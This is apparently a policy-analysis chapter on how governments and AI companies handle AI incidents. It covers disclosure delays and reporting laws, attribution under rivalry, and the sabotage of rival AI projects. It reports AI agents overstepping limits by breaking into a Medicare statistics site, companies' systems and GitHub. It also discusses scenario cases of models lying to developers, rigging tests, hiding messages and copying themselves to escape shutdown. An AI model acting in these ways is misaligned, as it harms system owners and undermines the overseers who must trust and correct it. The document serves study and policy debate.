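The Soviet Union acknowledged the Chernobyl accident only after fallout had been detected in Sweden. Soviet civil defence officials had urged warning people quickly, but the Communist Party and the KGB feared for their own legitimacy. On the morning of 28 April 1986, two days after the accident, staff at Sweden's Forsmark power station found radioactivity on workers passing a monitor. Jensen and Lindhe's *Monitoring the fallout* describes how the station partly evacuated the site before it became clear that levels had risen all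 along the Swedish east coast. The Soviet Union acknowledged the accident that evening, according to two Swedish surveyors' recollections in the Geological Survey of Sweden's *Airborne gamma radiation measurements after the Chernobyl accident*. A record at the National Security Archive shows that the Politburo agreed to a press announcement the same day. The dates suggest that the Swedish alarm hastened the admission, though they don't prove it.

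The Soviet government released only terse bulletins for the next week. Three weeks after the accident, *Pravda* admitted that the delay had caused widespread public anxiety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Chernobyl Secrecy Fallout* (1986).

Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl accident, and it came into force a month later. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* lists 136 parties. The IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* requires a state that has a nuclear accident to "forthwith notify" the countries that it may physically affect. The duty depends on radiation crossing a border, so a waste explosion like Kyshtym's, whose fallout landed in the Urals, might not trigger it today.

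### Whether a datacentre incident would leave a trace

An AI that lies to its developer or sabotages research on one company's computers produces nothing that outsiders could measure. The evidence is mostly log files, which the company owns and can delete.

There might still be indirect signs. A large training run uses a great deal of electricity, so a sudden stop could show up in the datacentre's power consumption or in the heat it gives off. But a broken cooling pump or the normal end of the run could also explain the stop, and the company could hide it by giving the chips other work. Customers might notice that a model had disappeared, and foreign spies might read the staff's messages. As at Sverdlovsk, most of these signs would mean little until somebody had a reason to connect them, probably because someone had talked.

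An agent that breaks into someone else's computers leaves traces there, but the owner may not find them. Hugging Face noticed the July attack itself. Services Australia, which runs the country's public health insurance scheme, Medicare, learned that an OpenAI agent had broken into one of its websites only because OpenAI told it. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed that the break-in might otherwise have gone undiscovered.

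Even the developer has to search hard for incidents. OpenAI said it was using about 7,000 specialised chips, costing more than $500,000 a day, to review some 50 petabytes of data for possible incidents. Outsiders who lack those records have little chance of finding an incident that stayed inside the company unless an employee tells them.

### The Medicare portal

The agent, which lacked the safeguards that public models have, was looking up medical spending for an internal OpenAI test. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health body. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, it turned to another body's website, which publishes Medicare statistics, and hacked past the restrictions. It saw aggregate statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records.

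Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses government emails to compile a timeline of what happened next. By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had documented the incident, which it found by reviewing billions of past agent runs. On 10 September, 29 days later, OpenAI emailed Services Australia's mailbox for tips from the public. The agency's staff opened the email a day and a half later, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the site offline that evening. The prime minister's office learned of the incident on 19 September.

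The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the break-in the following week and complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to report it. OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Kwon later told the parliamentary inquiry that OpenAI's response was not good enough and that the company should have shared partial information sooner.

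Nothing published so far shows that OpenAI meant to conceal the incident, or that it waited for fear of falling behind. OpenAI searched for such cases, reported this one to an agency that hadn't noticed it, and offered supporting evidence. Still, a company that was stalling could give the same explanation, and four weeks is a long time to leave a known vulnerability open on a government website.

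Ordinary bureaucracy can cause delays longer than OpenAI's 29 days, even without an AI race. According to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*, auditors examined 165 data breaches that Services Australia had reported to the privacy regulator since 2018. The government agency had reported 117 of them at least 50 days after learning of them. Those breaches had to meet a different legal test, so the figures aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's.

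Officials also wanted some control over when the public heard. A senior security official at Services Australia wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree to publish nothing about the incident without mutual consent. The government had not yet announced anything, and the agency was still checking its logs. A government that learns of a warning shot may therefore help keep it quiet for a while, for reasons that seem responsible to the people involved.

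### Gemini's three break-ins

Google took a different view of what it owed the public. In May 2026 Irregular, an Israeli security firm, was testing the hacking skills of Google's Gemini model. Irregular asked Gemini to break into a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real one, and had mistakenly left the test connected to the internet. Gemini guessed a password to get into one real company's systems and found login details online for two others. Google says Gemini stopped each time before doing any damage.

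Irregular told Google about the break-ins in late July. Google published nothing until *Wall Street Journal* reporters asked in September, according to Yeni Şafak's *Google confirms AI model breached three real companies in May test*. Google compared the break-ins to a bug bounty, a scheme in which companies reward hackers for finding weaknesses. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google also said it didn't need to announce them because its safety checks had worked as intended. The comparison is weak because companies that run bug bounties invite the hackers to test their systems.

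Google chose not to tell the public about the incident, but it says it notified the authorities, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. Irregular says the investigation included contacting the affected organisations, in a statement published in TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing*.

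Irregular had notified every AI company affected by the same problem in late July. Anthropic and Meta announced their own cases before the newspaper reported on Google's, so companies with similar information made different decisions about publishing it. Google's reasons may have been sincere, because its model stopped itself, which is less alarming than carrying on, as Anthropic's did. But that comparison would have been useful to the public in August, when people were trying to work out how common such incidents were and whether all models behaved alike.

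### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most capable models to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Critical incidents include a loss of control that kills or injures someone. They also include a model deceiving its developer to evade controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

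The break-ins in Australia and in Irregular's test injured nobody, so they probably fall outside this definition. Agent-4's lies to OpenBrain would probably fall within it, but the 15 days start only when the developer discovers the incident. A company with ambiguous evidence could say for weeks that it was still investigating whether an incident had occurred.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of models that pose systemic risks to report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as a model copying its own weights to an outside system.

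Australia had no equivalent rule when OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare site. Its government is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents, which OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome. OpenAI has also set itself deadlines, though it decides which incidents are ready for disclosure. In September, news reports circulated by Australian officials said it would publish ready incidents within six business days and incidents needing a minor investigation within twelve.

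A duty to report works only if someone can tell when a company breaks it, and for an incident inside a datacentre that person is usually an employee. The California act protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents when they report a specific and substantial danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to report internally. The act doesn't cover reports to newspapers, so it wouldn't have protected the person who leaked the Agent-4 memo to the *New York Times*. European law also protects people who go public about a breach of the AI Act if, for example, they have already told the authorities and nobody has acted.

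Whistleblower protection makes a hidden incident more likely to be exposed, and fines for late reports make exposure more expensive for the company. Both give the company less reason to hide an incident from its own government. None of these laws requires a government that receives a report to share it with a rival power.

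## Suspicion that the rival caused or invented the incident

A government may not believe the obvious account of an AI incident. If the incident damaged its own country, it may suspect that the rival engineered it. If the rival warns it about a misaligned AI, the government may suspect a trick to make it stop developing AI.

It is reasonable to suspect that a rival caused or invented an incident, because rivals do attack each other's computers and lie about it. In *AI 2027*, American cyberattacks, together with the precautions China takes against them, slow DeepCent by 25% in December 2027 and 40% by February 2028. DeepCent has to check its training data repeatedly in case the Americans have poisoned it. A DeepCent engineer who finds a model behaving strangely can't easily tell whether the model is misaligned or the Americans have tampered with it.

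### Four meetings about one cyberattack

Players faced the problem of attribution in Robot Insurgency, an exercise run by RAND, an American research organisation. RAND ran it four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025, and *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise. The players had two hours and played the senior officials on the US National Security Council who advise the President in a crisis.

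The meeting opens after a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted much of the United States, and intelligence reports describe similar attacks around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the game, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and are taking control of factories. Their motives are unknown.

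In all four runs, the players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. They regarded an attack by China as an act of war and wanted an assertive response to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. They thought the United States would need China's rapid cooperation if a rogue AI was responsible, because networks would have to be locked down before the agents spread further.

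If the United States wrongly blamed China for a rogue AI's attack, it would leave the real attacker alone and antagonise the country whose help it needed most. It could hardly ask China for close cooperation while mobilising against it around Taiwan.

The players looked for "no-regret" steps that would make sense whoever was to blame. These included strengthening defences for critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating datacentres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. Such steps give investigators more time. But the players also said uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses.

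A simple calculation shows how that fear can squeeze out the option of waiting. Let *p* be the chance that China is responsible, and suppose that the only alternative is a rogue AI. Confronting China by mistake costs 100, and cooperating with China by mistake costs 60. Taking only the no-regret steps for a week costs 15, after which investigators will know the answer. The expected costs are:

- 100(1 − *p*) for confronting China now
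- 60*p* for cooperating with China now
- 15 for waiting

Waiting is best whenever *p* is between 25% and 85%, so the government needs to be fairly sure before it acts. If officials expect another attack within days, the harm from waiting rises to 40, and waiting is no longer best at any value of *p*. The government then acts immediately, and confronts China if it thinks the chance of Chinese guilt is above 62.5%. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that good defences can help prevent a mistaken confrontation by making it less harmful to wait.

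The exercise did not make players decide whether to believe the investigators, which is one of the hardest parts of the problem, because the organisers told them in the second turn that rogue agents were responsible. In a real crisis, some officials would probably suspect that China had built the agents and disguised them. Smith and colleagues also don't report how many players favoured each response. None of the 50 players represented China. Seventeen were current or former officials, 11 of them in a single run, and the rest were analysts.

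The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, held a crisis exercise in Washington on 8 April 2025, with players representing China and American bodies such as the CIA and the State Department. According to the institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), the exercise began with ambiguous intelligence that an AI company might have lost control of a system. Later developments included infrastructure weaknesses, signs of foreign interference and the possibility that China had discovered AGI.

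RAND's players first faced an attack that might have been China's and then learned that an AI was responsible. The Washington exercise reversed this order, starting with a possible AI accident and later giving players reasons to suspect foreign interference. Real investigators could easily find evidence in the Washington order, and late signs of interference might make people who had accepted the accident explanation feel they had been naive. The Institute doesn't report what its teams decided, so we can't tell from the exercise whether the signs changed anyone's mind. One participant, Peter Huang, complained that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of the contingencies.

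### Would a wrong guess lead to retaliation?

Robert Wright, who writes about AI and foreign policy, argued in July 2026 that blaming the wrong party for an AI incident could start a world war. In NonZero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem*, he recounts the argument that followed. In his scenario, a group with no state ties uses an AI agent to black out part of the American grid. American hawks blame China on circumstantial evidence, and an unwise president attacks the Chinese grid in return. China retaliates, and the conflict escalates to missiles. Wright thinks this is unlikely in the next year or two, but likely enough to justify an effort to prevent it.

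The attacker he describes is a human group that deliberately uses an AI, but a misaligned agent could cause the same confusion. The attack on Hugging Face prompted his warning. When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, it suspected an AI agent but learned only the following week that OpenAI was responsible, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026).

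Shashank Joshi, *The Economist*'s Washington bureau chief, disagreed with both parts of Wright's scenario. He thought people were unlikely to wrongly blame China for a non-state group's attack on critical infrastructure. Even if they did, he said, the evidence suggests that retaliation is broadly limited and doesn't spiral. A second critic, whom Wright describes only as well known in AI policy, wrote that "we wouldn't jump to a conclusion" if the grid failed and either China or a rogue AI might be responsible.

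Wright replies that both critics assume a president who appoints honest, capable intelligence officials and listens to them. He doubts that this describes President Trump or will describe every later president. He adds that Americans tend to imagine Xi Jinping as free to act rationally, though Xi may sometimes have to indulge nationalist opinion at home. He also argues that foreign policy experts rely too much on leaders being rational, but admits that his evidence is mainly the two critics' replies.

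The history of cyberattacks partly supports Joshi. In 2017 two pieces of malicious software, North Korea's WannaCry and Russia's NotPetya, spread far beyond their targets. Martin, in *Control. Ownership. Perspective*, calls them "malicious accidents", because North Korea surely didn't mean to hit both Russia and China, and Russia surely didn't mean to shut a chocolate factory in Tasmania. Western governments still publicly blamed the two states. The United States took about seven months to do so in each case, which gave officials time to check their evidence. It responded with sanctions and criminal charges, without using military force, and neither incident escalated.

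Those attacks mostly cost companies money, though WannaCry also disrupted British hospitals. The RAND players faced 26 deaths and the prospect of more, and they said the attack would be an act of war if China had launched it. Players in a game may talk more boldly than officials would act. Still, their reaction suggests that a government might respond more harshly to a lethal attack than governments did to the 2017 attacks. The players did behave as the anonymous critic predicted in one respect, by looking for steps that didn't depend on knowing the culprit.

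Officials also have a good reason to suspect a hostile state first. In August 2026, Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote that Iran was widely believed to have got into the water supply systems of Minnesota and possibly seven other states, in an attack that had nothing to do with AI. As long as nation states carry out most serious attacks on infrastructure, investigators should suspect one first when a water plant fails, and they will be slow to recognise the first case caused by an AI.

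Even when others correctly conclude that a rogue AI caused an incident, they may still blame the country it came from. The military analyst Jack Watling said that commanders are accountable for everything their forces do, whether people or machines do it. Martin thinks the owners of AI agents should be accountable in the same way, and he points out that Western governments already held North Korea and Russia responsible for damage they hadn't intended. The rule is sensible for making companies careful, but between rivals it gives China a reason to deny that its agents escaped, because admitting this could hurt it almost as much as being caught in a deliberate attack, which it would also have reason to deny.

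How people judge an intrusion also depends on who owns the agent. In the summer of 2026, an agent that the British government's AI Security Institute was testing broke into GitHub, an American company that stores software. The institute admitted the mistake, and Martin praised its candour. He thought the security expert Bruce Schneier had a point in wondering what crisis would have followed if a Chinese model had attacked Hugging Face. Stella Biderman, who runs the AI research group EleutherAI, told the *Washington Post* that people would have considered it an act of cyberwarfare.

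### The *Maine* and the Norwegian rocket

On 15 February 1898, the American battleship *Maine* blew up in Havana harbour, and about 260 of her crew died. Spain, which ruled Cuba, was fighting a rebellion there that many Americans sympathised with. The ship's captain asked the public to suspend judgement. Within days, Philip Alger, one of the US Navy's leading explosives experts, told a newspaper that no known mine could by itself have caused such a blast, and that fires in ships' coal bunkers were a more common cause of explosions.

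Spain proposed a joint investigation, which the United States declined. A Navy court of inquiry spent about a month on the case, relying heavily on divers who could see little in the muddy water. It concluded that a mine had gone off under the ship and ignited its ammunition, but it couldn't say who had laid the mine. A Spanish inquiry blamed an accident inside the ship, partly because witnesses had seen no column of water and no dead fish. By then much of the American press had blamed Spain. The United States declared war on 25 April.

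The evidence available before the war was enough to raise serious doubt, but not to establish the cause. Engineers didn't expose the wreck until 1911, and a second board again blamed a mine, though in a different place. In 1976, a study led by Admiral Hyman Rickover concluded that the explosion had probably started inside the ship, perhaps from a coal fire. A computer analysis for *National Geographic* in 1998 reopened the question. The United States had other reasons to fight Spain and might have gone to war without the explosion.

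The Navy also had a stake in the finding. If a bunker fire had destroyed the *Maine*, the Navy's own design or crew would have been at fault, whereas a mine would have made the Navy a victim. An AI company whose agent does serious damage has a similar stake, because it will look better if foreign hackers turn out to have been controlling the agent. A government that relies on the company's account should take that incentive into consideration. Even proof of a mine wouldn't have shown that Spain laid it, because Spain had little to gain from bringing the United States into the war and the Cuban rebels had more.

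A false alarm in January 1995 ended much better. Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. It looked to Russian radar operators like a missile that an American submarine might fire to blind Russia's defences before a larger attack. Norway had told Russia and other countries about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice hadn't reached the radar crew. The alarm went up to President Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time.

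Within minutes, the radar showed the rocket heading away from Russia, and the alarm ended. Some analysts doubt that Russia ever came close to launching its missiles, because relations with the United States were fairly warm and a nuclear war was unlikely to begin with a single rocket.

In the 1995 Norwegian rocket incident, the Russians got decisive evidence from their own radar while they still had time to use it, so they didn't have to take Norway's word for anything. In 1898, the Americans couldn't have learned what sank the USS Maine by watching the harbour, and they turned down a joint inquiry with Spain that might at least have given both countries the same facts.

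An attack by rogue AI agents would probably fall between these cases. Damage in China itself would be one useful sign that China wasn't behind it. The RAND players heard at the start that similar attacks were happening worldwide. If they could have confirmed that Chinese power stations were failing too, a deliberate Chinese attack would have looked less likely, though still possible, since careless attackers can harm their own side, as NotPetya did when it hit Russian companies.

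Investigators would also have to worry about forged evidence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that advanced AI could make miscalculation in a crisis worse by enabling large-scale deception, including by third parties. A log file that implicates Beijing is much easier to fake than the rocket's path was, and a capable misaligned agent might have its own reasons to write one.

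### The summit of June 2028

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, no disaster has occurred when the American and Chinese governments meet in June 2028. The American delegates consult their AI, Safer-4, during the talks, and the Chinese delegates consult DeepCent-2. Safer-4 strongly suspects that DeepCent-2 is only pretending to be aligned. The American diplomats tell their Chinese counterparts this and say they can prove it if China gives them access to DeepCent-2's weights.

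China's leaders suspect a ruse and refuse to hand over the weights. They would have good reason to refuse even if they half believed the warning, because the weights are the Chinese project's most valuable asset, and a rival that had them could copy the system or search it for weaknesses to attack. They also can't tell from the request whether the warning is honest, since a dishonest American government would have asked for the weights too.

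The Americans then offer a set of tests, designed by Safer-4, which China can run in its own datacentres. This is a much better offer, because China gives nothing away. The Chinese have some of their older models build and run the tests, and DeepCent-2 passes. The talks stall after the Americans ask whether DeepCent-2 might have sabotaged the tests, and how long it has effectively been in charge of security at the datacentres.

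If DeepCent-2 controls the computers on which the tests run, a misaligned version of it can pass almost as reliably as an aligned one. Suppose China's leaders put the chance of misalignment at 30%, and an aligned system passes 99% of the time and a misaligned one 95%. A pass then lowers their estimate only to 29%. On machines that DeepCent-2 had never had access to, a misaligned system might pass only 20% of the time. A pass would then lower the estimate to 8%, and a failure would raise it to 97%. So where China ran the tests mattered more than who had designed them.

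The Americans were therefore right to ask their question, but the Chinese delegates had little reason to welcome it. As they saw it, the Americans had proposed a test, lost, and started to dispute the result. DeepCent-2, the accused system, was also advising the delegation, which can't have made them more receptive. It had spent months advising the government and working with the armed forces, and it had produced what *AI 2027* calls "mountains of convincing evidence" that it was trustworthy.

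In July DeepCent-2 admits to Safer-4 that it is completely misaligned, but in a form it can easily deny, perhaps through hidden meanings in its published writing. People can't see these meanings themselves, so the White House has to take Safer-4's word for them, and China doesn't trust Safer-4.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues consider whether a lie detector could have convinced China that the warning was true. AIs might be able to build excellent ones by then, and American officials could connect themselves to one and swear that DeepCent-2 was a traitor. But China wouldn't trust a detector that American AIs had built, and DeepCent-2 might have rigged a Chinese one to make honest Americans look like liars. Even a working detector would show only that the officials believed what they said, and they could be mistaken.

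### Why a rival's warning carries little information

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it and isn't bound by it, and the recipient can't check it. In the standard analysis, published in 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel found that cheap talk can carry information when the two sides want similar things, but carries less as their interests move apart.

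The American warning at the summit illustrates why. Suppose the United States knows whether DeepCent-2 is misaligned and China doesn't. If China stops using the system, the United States gains 3 from its rival's delay. If the system is misaligned, the United States also avoids a disaster, and its total gain is 10. Sending a warning doesn't reduce these gains, so the United States would send one whether or not the system was misaligned, as long as China might believe it.

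If China initially thinks there is a 30% chance that an AI system is misaligned, the effect of an American warning depends on how often China expects false alarms. If it thinks the United States would certainly warn it about a misaligned system, and would warn it about a safe one 90% of the time, the warning raises its estimate only to 32%. If it thought the United States would warn it about a safe system only 10% of the time, the same warning would raise the estimate to 81%.

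The United States wants China to stop whether or not the Chinese system is safe, so China can't use an American warning to tell which is the case. A misaligned Chinese system could harm Americans too, which gives the United States a stronger motive to send a true warning but doesn't help China distinguish it from a false one. A warning is informative when the sender would prefer the recipient to carry on if the system were safe. A country whose economy depended on DeepCent's models would meet this condition, so China could learn more from that country's warning than from an American one.

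A reputation for honesty can help when the two sides expect to deal with each other for years. A government may decide not to lie because people will ignore its next warning if a false alarm is exposed. Reputation matters less in the last months of a race, when neither side expects to need it for long. A false alarm about misalignment is also hard to expose, because the accuser can always say that the system is hiding its misalignment.

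A government's denial also gives outsiders almost no evidence, because it would probably deny involvement whether or not it was guilty. In November 2025, Anthropic accused a Chinese state-sponsored group of using its Claude Code model to attack about 30 organisations, with the model doing 80–90% of the work. Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* reports that Anthropic had "high confidence" in this, that independent agencies hadn't yet confirmed it, and that a Chinese embassy spokesman called it "unfounded speculation". Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute praised Anthropic for its openness but asked how it had identified the attackers. A fuller answer would have made the accusation easier to check, but might also have helped future attackers avoid being identified.

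### What would make a warning credible

One remedy is to give the recipient evidence it can reproduce. The United States could explain to China how Agent-4's training went wrong and which questions exposed its lies, instead of just telling China that DeepCent-2 is misaligned. Chinese engineers could then train a small model by the same method, on isolated computers, and see whether it starts to lie. If it did, they would not need to trust the American account.

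They could also check the tests by training one model to deceive its operators, mixing it in with several honest ones, and seeing whether the tests identify it. If the tests missed the deceptive model, their results for DeepCent-2 would be unreliable too.

Sharing the method for reproducing the problem can help a rival build a better system, because it reveals what went wrong with a powerful one. The Chinese might also fear that the American instructions contained a trap. Small models may not show the same faults as large ones, so failing to reproduce the problem in a small model wouldn't prove that DeepCent-2 was safe.

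The other remedy is a warning that requires the sender to give something up. Suppose that China will listen only if the United States gives up something worth 5, for example by pausing its own best system for a time. A true warning is still worthwhile, because the United States gains 10 and gives up 5. A false one would gain only 3 for the same sacrifice, so a bluffer would keep quiet. Any sacrifice between 3 and 10 would deter a bluffer but not an honest government. Below 3, a bluffer would still send the warning, and above 10, even an honest government would stay silent.

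In *AI 2027*, China took one American warning seriously, although it wasn't addressed to China. After OpenBrain gave up Agent-4 and its lead, DeepCent began to suspect its own model. A company that only wanted to trick its rival would be unlikely to weaken itself first. When China didn't take the Americans' June warning seriously, they were asking it to make a sacrifice while they raced ahead. But other things had also changed by June, above all DeepCent-2's influence over the Chinese government, so the story doesn't prove that OpenBrain's sacrifice made the difference.

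A sacrifice by the sender shows only that it believes its own warning. The American diplomats were relying on Safer-4's suspicion, so China would also have had to trust the judgement of an American AI. Evidence that the recipient can reproduce avoids this problem and doesn't require the sender to give up its lead. But it takes time, and it works best if the recipient still has engineers and computers that its own AI doesn't control.

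### Accusations over the origin of COVID-19

Both suspicions appeared in the dispute between the United States and China over where COVID-19 came from. In March 2020, Zhao Lijian, a spokesman for the Chinese foreign ministry, suggested without good evidence that the US Army might have brought the virus to Wuhan. At the end of April, President Trump said he had seen evidence that gave him high confidence that the virus came from a Wuhan laboratory, but that he couldn't reveal it. The same day, the American intelligence agencies said they were still investigating whether the outbreak had begun with infected animals or a laboratory accident.

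The American and Chinese governments both faced anger at home over their handling of COVID-19. This gave each a motive to blame the other whatever the truth was, so a neutral listener could learn little from either accusation. By August 2021, four American intelligence agencies leaned with low confidence towards a natural origin, one leaned with moderate confidence towards a laboratory accident, and others were undecided. The agencies agreed that China hadn't developed the virus as a weapon.

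Better evidence had existed at the start. The authorities in Wuhan closed the market linked to many early cases on 1 January 2020 and disinfected it. They took swabs, but the live animals were gone before anyone could test them properly. An international team from the World Health Organization (WHO) began work in the city only a year later, and its members said China didn't give them the raw data they had requested on early patients. In July 2021, China rejected a WHO plan for further work that included audits of Wuhan's laboratories. Foreign scientists didn't see genetic data from any of the swabs until early 2023, when they saw data from some of them.

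China's refusals were weak evidence of guilt, though they looked suspicious. A government hiding an accident would have refused, but so might one that saw the request as an American attempt to humiliate it. China's leaders could refuse access to DeepCent-2's weights for either reason. Even asking for access could provoke retaliation. After Australia called for an independent inquiry in April 2020, China imposed heavy tariffs on Australian barley, officially because Australia was selling it too cheaply.

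Unlike the explosion of the *Maine*, the accusations didn't lead to fighting, but they damaged relations and made a joint investigation harder. In June 2025 a WHO advisory group reported that most of the available evidence supported an animal origin, but that it couldn't rule out a laboratory accident without information that China still hadn't provided.

After an AI incident, a suspicious rival would need to see the system as it was that day, including its weights, its logs and the computers it used. Engineers who retrain the model and wipe the servers that night may make everyone safer, but they also destroy this evidence. Before starting repairs, they could keep a sealed copy of all three and give another country a digital fingerprint of it, a short code that would reveal any later change to the copy. The rival would learn nothing about the system from the code. If the company later agreed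 to open the copy, the rival could check that nobody had altered it since the day of the incident, but not that it was complete or honest when it was made.

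## Sabotage or attack on a project that may be out of control

A rival may believe that the leader's AI is misaligned and not trust the leader to deal with it. The rival could then try to disable the project with malware, saboteurs or missiles. It already feared that the leader would succeed and dominate it, and after the warning shot it also has reason to fear that the leader will lose control of a system that could harm everyone. The incident may also seem like a good time to attack, because the leader's engineers might be distracted and its best system switched off.

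The same facts can give the rival a reason to wait. If the leader pauses to fix its system, the rival can catch up without attacking. An attack might also cut power to the monitoring computers or kill the engineers trying to contain the system.

A rough calculation shows how these considerations compete. Let *h* be the chance that the project will seriously harm the rival if the rival leaves it alone, through either dominance or a loss of control. Let *w* be the chance that an attack would prevent that harm. If retaliation would cost the rival 40% as much as the harm itself, attacking is worthwhile when

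*w* × *h* > 0.4

If *h* is 50% and *w* is 70%, their product is 0.35 and the rival waits. A warning shot that raises *h* to 70% brings the product to 0.49, and the rival attacks. But if the leader responds to the warning by shutting the system down, *h* might fall to 30%, which lowers the product to 0.21 and leaves the rival no reason to attack. If the system may already have copied itself elsewhere, *w* might fall to 50%. The product is then 0.35 even with *h* at 70%, so attacking is again a bad choice. These numbers are invented, but the example suggests that the leader's conduct in the days after a warning shot could matter as much as the warning.

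### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that states will sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, and that the prospect of sabotage deters such bids. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Their argument covers misalignment because a rival's very powerful AI would threaten other states' survival whether or not the rival kept control of it.

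"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a ladder of possible attacks. Spies first find out what the project is doing. Hackers or insiders then secretly corrupt its training data or make its chips fail more often. If that isn't enough, the attacker openly launches a cyberattack on the datacentre's cooling or power supply, then bombs the datacentre, and finally threatens targets unrelated to AI.

Oscar Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the argument into three premises in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. He assumes that the United States leads and China does the sabotage, though he notes that Russia may have more reason to attack because it can't otherwise compete. He also estimates the probability of each premise, given the ones before it:

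- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence (about 70%).
- China therefore carries out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (about 60%).
- The United States backs down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

Multiplying these estimates gives about a 25% chance that MAIM slows AI development by six months or more. If evidence of misalignment raised each estimate to 80%, the result would roughly double to 51%, but the same evidence can raise one estimate and lower another.

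### What China would have to fear

The main objection to the first premise is that China has nuclear weapons. Delaney thinks even an early superintelligence would struggle to disable all of them, so perhaps dozens of warheads would remain for retaliation. The political scientist James Fearon goes further in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). He argues that AGI won't make a disarming first strike reliable, because the defender can use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its command systems off the internet, and the attacker can't rehearse the whole operation. Karl Mueller, another contributor, replies in effect that leaders act on what they believe, so a false fear of such a strike could still provoke an attack.

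Evidence of misalignment would give China reason to worry about a threat that its nuclear weapons may not deter. Nuclear weapons deter governments because governments don't want to lose their cities, but a misaligned AI might not care about cities. An AI that outwitted its developer would also give Chinese officials a reason to take superintelligence more seriously. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's methods will lead to superintelligence.

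A country that can't trust its best AI will find it harder to use that AI to dominate anyone. But China might not count on the US to be cautious. Hendrycks and colleagues think that officials in a race could accept a more than 10% risk of losing control if the alternative was falling behind. For comparison, they report that the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of the first atomic test igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

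### Whether an attack would help

Delaney points out that superintelligence has no clear threshold, so even a frightened government may not know when to act. The United States could enlarge its training runs in small steps, none alarming enough to justify a Chinese attack. But he notes that NATO deters Russian aircraft without announcing exactly when it would shoot one down, and that China could show its limits by starting with mild attacks.

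A warning shot is a distinct event, unlike a gradual build-up, but China may not hear about it if the company keeps it secret. Even if China does hear, the incident shows only that the system is untrustworthy, and a weak system can be untrustworthy for years before it becomes dangerous to a foreign state.

Hendrycks and colleagues consider sabotage relatively easy. They write that nobody can currently defend an above-ground datacentre from hypersonic missiles, and that building one underground takes three to five times as long and can push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Michael Mazarr of RAND disagrees, arguing in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the basic threat isn't credible because neither country could carry it out without nuclear weapons. He was returning to criticisms from an earlier essay he co-wrote, *Seeking stability in the competition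 for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025).

Most of this debate is about delaying a rival, but some attacks that would do so could undermine efforts to contain a misaligned system. Hendrycks and colleagues see an advantage in the fact that training runs often go wrong unpredictably, since this helps to disguise a cyberattack. That disguise also makes it harder for the project's engineers to learn why their model is misbehaving, and a missile strike could destroy the logs they need to find out.

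A cyberattack might also make the leading project more dependent on the suspect system. OpenBrain relies on Agent-4 for its computer security, so switching Agent-4 off would be most dangerous while Chinese hackers were attacking.

If the system has already escaped, destroying its datacentre may achieve nothing. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes an exercise in Washington based on *AI 2027*, as one participant remembers it. The players received about the clearest warning they could have hoped for and shut the AI down internationally, but this took a few months, and by then a very capable copy was hiding on a few computers. Most of the players concluded that they had lost. The exercise is a reason to ask whether a system has escaped before attacking it, but it isn't evidence that a real system would have got away, because the organisers decided how well the AI could hide.

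China would also have to accept the risk of retaliation. Delaney expects it to be much less willing to fire missiles than to launch cyberattacks, which states already use against each other. China might not attack at all if it thought it could copy American progress quickly. That would seem more feasible if a warning shot made the United States pause, although if China stole the suspect model, it would get the same misalignment.

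### How the United States might respond
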